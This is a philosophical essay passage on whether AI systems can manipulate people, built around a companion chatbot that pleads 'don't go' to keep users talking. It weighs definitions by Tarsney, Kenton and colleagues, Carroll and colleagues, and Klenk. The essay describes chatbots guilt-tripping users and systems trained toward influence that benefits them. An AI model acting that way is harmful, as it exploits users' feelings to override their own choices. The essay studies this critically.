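The woman stays because she feels guilty, but it is unclear whether the pleading reply occurs because it tends to make people stay out of guilt. In the fifteen-minute experiment, anger, not guilt, explained the extra messages. About a fifth of those who answered the plea pushed back, one of them with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". If most people who answer such pleas are annoyed or just being polite, training may favour pleading for reasons that have little to do with guilt.

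Whether the influence explains the reply depends on how specifically we describe the influence. "Making people feel guilty" may not explain the reply at all. "Keeping people talking" does, but it also covers a chatbot that keeps people talking by being funny. A description in between seems best, such as "keeping people talking who have decided to go and still want to". That would exclude most people who stay for the jokes, since they have usually changed their minds. It seems to fit manipulative farewells better. De Freitas and colleagues hand-coded 250 conversations that continued after such a farewell, and 75.4% of participants said again that they meant to leave.

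A chatbot that pleads only because characters in novels do is a difficult case. It is more natural to say that it begins to meet the condition when somebody sees the logs and keeps the pleading because the figures are good than to say that it meets the condition already, because characters in novels plead as real people do and real people plead because it works. That second reading stretches the condition too far, since a parrot that had picked up "don't go" from its owner would then be manipulating visitors. On the first reading, as with accounts that rely on a human breach, the reply becomes manipulative although nothing has changed for the users. But to tell whether it was manipulative, the woman at least needs to find out something about the chatbot that spoke to her, not how conscientious its designers were.

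### Choosing a concept

The ordinary concept of manipulation may require a manipulator with a mind or duties. If so, Pepp and colleagues also propose choosing the concept that best serves our purposes, even if this means revising the ordinary one. They argue that a concept covering machines suits regulation. People need protection from manipulative advertising whether or not anybody intended its effects, and a regulator who first had to settle whether algorithms have intentions or duties might never regulate the advertising.

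Klenk gives a related reason, which is that unintended manipulation by AI may be a much greater threat than deliberate manipulation by people using AI. Financial law shows that regulators can act against manipulation without requiring intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a review of possible definitions, notes that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. It also reports the legal scholar Lauren Willis's observation that most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence, which is awkward when an algorithm wrote the advertisement.

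The explanatory condition isn't easy to prove either. A regulator would have to find out what the training favoured, and Carroll and colleagues point out that nearly all popular recommender systems are proprietary. When Twitter published parts of its algorithm, it left out the models' weights, which an auditor would need most. Still, a regulator can demand weights and training records, but couldn't learn from any document whether an algorithm has duties.

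A concept that suits regulators may not help people with other questions. In 1893 the US Supreme Court classified tomatoes as vegetables for tariff purposes, but this didn't change their botanical classification. Similarly, learning that the reply counts as manipulation for regulatory purposes won't much help the woman decide whether to resent it. But the ordinary concept of manipulation may be less settled than the botanical classification of tomatoes, since people may go on calling a chatbot manipulative after they learn how it works. In that case, revising the concept may only mean deciding a question that ordinary usage leaves open.

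### What would she choose on reflection?

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney (2024) also starts from a practical purpose, which is to hold AI to stricter standards than people. We tolerate a lawyer telling the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, because we expect lawyers to exaggerate and we discount what they say. Mild exaggeration could do more damage coming from a system that talks to millions of people and adapts to each of them.

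Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has been presented with all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is. He doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. The choice she would endorse is the one she would want her actual self to make, which may differ from what she would do under the better conditions. For example, a woman who already had the timetable in front of her would have no reason to look up her train, but she could still advise her less informed self to do so.

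To apply this to the farewell example, we would tell the woman what anyone can find out about companion apps and give her a quiet morning to think. If she then said she should have gone to bed, the reply moved her away from what she would endorse, but it didn't if she said the extra minute was worth it.

Tarsney's standard doesn't require anyone else to decide what is good for a person, which is one of its attractions. He worries that a system designed to lead people to the objectively right choice might exaggerate the benefits of exercise, or hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people keep believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. His standard would count such tactics as misleading if they led people away from what they would endorse once informed.

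The standard considers only the outcome of an influence and ignores the method. On Tarsney's definition, an assistant that shames a man into taking his blood pressure tablets doesn't manipulate him if he would endorse taking them after a morning studying the evidence, even though it used the same method as Irving. Wood would probably disagree, since the man might endorse taking the tablets without endorsing shame as a way of deciding to take them.

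The standard also covers honest mistakes. If a chatbot gives the woman the wrong train time, it moves her away from the choice she would endorse, so its statement counts as manipulative. Tarsney treats such errors as a separate problem, which he expects to shrink as systems become more capable, while manipulation gets worse. His definition doesn't separate the two, but adding Pepp and colleagues' condition would, because the tendency of wrong times to make people miss trains doesn't explain why the chatbot gave one.

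An evaluator applying Tarsney's standard directly would have to compare what people choose before hearing from a system, after hearing from it, and after informed reflection. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. He therefore proposes training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context, perhaps in a note under the chatbot's reply about how the app chooses what to say.

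### Benefit, incentive and secrecy

Researchers who build AI systems have looked for definitions that they can check against a system's training. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call a system's communication manipulative if it meets these conditions:

1. A person registers something from the system.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system.
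3. The response comes about because the system has bypassed the person's rational deliberation, because the person has adopted a faulty mental state, or because the person is under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

A response benefits a system if it helps the system achieve what its training rewards, so a system can benefit without having welfare. This lets Kenton and colleagues distinguish manipulation from error without mentioning intent. A chatbot that gives the wrong train time usually doesn't benefit from the mistake, but a companion app trained to prolong conversations does benefit when a user stays for another minute.

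Requiring that the system benefit is close to Pepp and colleagues' condition but not the same. Suppose a programming error makes a companion app start pleading with users, and they stay longer. Their response benefits the system by its own measure of success, so on Kenton and colleagues' definition the pleading can be manipulation from the start. On Pepp and colleagues' view it isn't manipulation, because its effect on users is not yet the reason the app pleads. The difference matters for separating manipulation from a glitch that happens to benefit the system, though it may not matter to someone deciding whether to fix the app.

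Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is very broad and could cover photographs of diseased lungs that put people off smoking, as well as stories or jokes that work by briefly making people believe something false. They accept this because they would rather know about such influence even when it does people good. That is sensible for a safety check, which should flag some harmless cases, but it is less satisfactory as an account of what manipulation is.

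Carroll and colleagues speak of incentives instead of benefits. A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so increases its reward in training. They warn that a system may never act on an incentive, for example because it lacks the data to discover that the behaviour increases reward. It may also behave manipulatively without an incentive, by imitating manipulative people in its training text. So one has to look at all of the training, not only at what it rewards.

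Their review also discusses intent, covertness and harm. They use "intent" in a fairly thin sense, to mean that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This excludes a system that tries something manipulative at random and never does it again. They don't settle on a definition, but in a phrase Tarsney quotes, they describe a system that acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", intentionally and covertly.

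Covertness seems the least promising of these ideas. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But guilt trips are rarely secret. Tonya may see exactly what Irving is doing and stay anyway, and he hasn't coerced her. When De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people an exchange that ended in a farewell, participants rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than a neutral one, so they noticed the tactics. The companion app's influence might still count as covert because few users know how it chooses its replies, but Carroll and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what a person has to be unaware of.

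### Lures and begging dogs

Definitions that combine an effect on the target with an explanation of the behaviour may apply to animals and plants as well as machines. An anglerfish waggles a fleshy lure in front of its mouth because this tends to bring smaller fish within reach, and those fish would have done better to stay away. Yet few people would put the anglerfish in the same category as Irving.

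The definitions restrict who can be a target, which is part of the answer. A small fish has no ways of choosing that it would endorse on reflection, so it can't be a target under Wood's definition. The condition about explanation excludes some animals that mislead people. A gardener may flinch from a harmless hoverfly because it looks like a wasp, but hoverflies have stripes because of the effect on birds, not on gardeners.

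Some cases remain, such as a dog that begs at the table because begging has worked before. Its owner gives it a sausage, although the vet has told him not to, and regrets it afterwards. The dog begs because begging tends to bypass his better judgement. A defender of the approach should accept that the dog manipulates him. Many dog owners would say so, and it is hardly stranger than saying the same of a four-year-old.

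Some AI researchers welcome the comparison with animals. Kenton and colleagues adapted their definition of *deception* from one biologists use for animal signals, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) also bases its definition on the study of animal deception. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easier to establish what benefits a machine than what benefits an animal, because biologists have to infer what helps an animal reproduce, while engineers can look up what they trained a system to do.

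A concept can usefully cover both animals and people. We call both a spider's web and a poacher's snare traps because of how they work, without implying that anybody has done wrong, although we may also blame the poacher. If "manipulation" is a word of this sort, then including the dog isn't a problem, but we need some other explanation of what the woman has to complain about.

### Norms for the target

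These definitions still depend on norms. Barnhill relies on ideals for belief, desire and emotion, Wood on rational decision-making, and Kenton and colleagues on faulty mental states. We can't say that Tonya feels too guilty without some idea of how guilty she ought to feel. So a critic may object that these definitions only replace norms for the manipulator with norms for the target.

Moving the norms from the manipulator to the woman's beliefs and emotions is enough for the purposes of the four claims, because claim 1 concerns only norms that bind the manipulator. Nobody doubts that such norms apply to the woman, and they can apply without binding her. If someone tricks a two-year-old into believing that the biscuits are finished, the child's belief is false and so falls short of an ideal for belief, but the child hasn't neglected any duty. For the ideal to apply, we only need to be able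 to measure the child's belief against it, as we check a clock for accuracy.

Moving the norms leaves a practical problem, because people disagree about what the norms require. Someone who thinks chatbots may have feelings will say a user should feel a little guilty about leaving one, while someone who thinks of them as machinery will say the user shouldn't feel guilty at all. When the influencer is a person, Noggle avoids such disputes by using the influencer's own view of what is ideal, but a chatbot may not have one. Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem with harm. To compare how people's opinions change on a platform with how they would have changed without it, we have to decide whether "without it" means a different platform, random recommendations or nothing at all.

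Tarsney leaves as much as possible to the target's own judgment. We don't need to know how guilty the woman should feel, only what she would endorse if she were informed and had time to think. Someone still has to decide which information is relevant and how much time is enough, but these are easier to agree on than the right amount of guilt. The drawback is that a person who has been thoroughly misled about her own worth might endorse almost anything, even after time to think. Barnhill can say that such a person's beliefs and feelings fall short even if that person endorses them.

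### A wrong or only a harm?

When Tonya learns that her leaving wouldn't have ruined anything, she will be angry with Irving as well as sorry about the lost hour. An account in terms of effects and their explanation covers what she lost and how she lost it, but it seems to leave out her grievance. Viruses harm people too, and a cough exists partly because it spreads the virus that causes it, yet nobody has a grievance against a virus.

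The target's interests explain some of the complaint. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) similarly uses "process harm" to mean harm that lies in how a system persuades someone, whatever she ends up doing. In the farewell example, the woman loses only a minute, but her interest in deciding for herself when to stop talking may matter more. Interests can also suffer without anyone doing wrong, though, as when a fever interferes with someone's ability to decide for herself.

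Rights do better, because violating someone's right wrongs her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions recent work by Cass Sunstein on a right against manipulation, which he applies to artificial intelligence, and by Thomas Douglas on a right to mental integrity. But a right is usually held against someone who has a duty to respect it. If no norm binds the chatbot, it has no such duty, so the woman can't have a right against it.

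Users might have a right against companies not to be exposed to manipulative machines. Similarly, tenants have a right to a home free of damp, and the landlord has the corresponding duty, even though the damp is what ruins their clothes. We can state the users' right only if machines can manipulate people, so accounts that allow this have an advantage over accounts that include claim 1. They also let us say, as we wanted to, that a designer who reads the logs and does nothing has failed to stop her chatbot from manipulating users.

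The right would also give the woman a claim even if everyone had taken care. A landlord who couldn't have known about the damp isn't to blame for it, but the tenants can still insist that he deal with it. Similarly, the woman could say that the chatbot had manipulated her and that the company must put this right, without accusing anyone of carelessness. If the company refused, she could blame it for refusing.

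Tonya can accuse Irving by saying, "You manipulated me." The woman can say the same words to the chatbot, but if norms don't bind it, they only describe what it did, and she has to direct her accusation elsewhere. This is a defect in the account if accusation is part of what "manipulation" means, but not if accusation is something we add when the manipulator is a person. Wood's reason for rejecting moralised definitions favours the second view. If "manipulation" names facts that can give us reasons to condemn someone, those facts may also be present when there is nobody to condemn.

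### Manipulated without a manipulator

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk tries to keep the grievance in the definition without requiring a manipulator. He distinguishes manipulative behaviour, which is what a manipulator does, from manipulated behaviour, which is what the target does as a result. He thinks philosophers have concentrated on the first and that the second needs its own account. He counts behaviour (including beliefs and feelings) as manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way.

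To support this, Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello's belief that Desdemona has betrayed him seems just as faulty when a machine planted it. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it, so the fault is not that the belief is false. If he had got the same belief from a bad dream, the belief would be tragic but not manipulated. Klenk concludes that the fault lies in how the belief came about, which violated something Othello was entitled to.

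A mental state can result from an injustice without being manipulated. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher David Enoch in which a kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar with nothing but a piano, and she comes to love playing it. The injustice led to her passion, but nobody would call the passion manipulated. Klenk's explanation is that the injustice wasn't needed, because she would have developed the same passion in similar circumstances without it, for example if a snowstorm had shut her in with a piano.

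Since an injustice need not have a perpetrator, a machine without intentions or duties can be part of one. Klenk models his account on what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of their own experience because their society lacks the words for it. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, many women were in this position, although no particular person had put them there. Klenk applies his account to a recommender system that leads people to believe someone rigged an election. If they are entitled to the truth, and the system makes them more likely to believe falsehoods, their belief is manipulated even if the system can't be manipulative.

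One of Klenk's examples suggests that this is too broad. The political theorist Langdon Winner described underpasses built so low that they kept some people from reaching the beach. Klenk holds that this architecture manipulates those people because it violates their entitlement to use the beach. It would be more natural to say that the underpasses stop them. A man who turns back at a locked gate hasn't been manipulated into going home, however unjust the lock is. A definition based on injustice seems to also need the requirement, found in Barnhill's and Wood's definitions, that manipulation affect how people think or choose.

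The account is also hard to test. One objection is that flirting or sulking can lead to manipulated behaviour without any injustice. Klenk replies that the injustice may be trivial, but that any case we are prepared to call manipulated will involve one. Klenk finds no injustice when Iago feints in a game of chess against Othello, and so concludes that Iago fooled Othello without manipulating him. These replies are consistent, but they make it difficult to imagine a case that would count against the view.

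Klenk also argues from people's disagreement about what makes something manipulation. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues, people agreed that stories such as Othello's were cases of manipulation, but disagreed about whether this was because the victim had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Klenk thinks that evolution has made us good at recognising cheats, so it would be surprising if most of these people were wrong. He suggests that their answers no longer conflict if they are all picking up on injustice. But people can be good at recognising something while having mistaken ideas about what it is, just as they could tell gold from brass long before anyone knew about atoms.

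"Injustice" is the hardest term to apply to the machine case. When the human Iago deceives Othello, Klenk locates the injustice in Iago's negligence about showing Othello reasons. If norms don't bind the cyborg, it can't be negligent, and the injustice has to come from something else. Klenk suggests an entitlement to the truth, which would cover the farewell example if the chatbot won't really be lonely. If the chatbot could be lonely and told the woman so truthfully, we would need another entitlement, such as one to leave a conversation without having to deal with the other party's feelings. People don't seem to have that entitlement against their friends, but they might have it against a company that sells them a friend. The injustice that explains why the woman stayed up would then be the company's.
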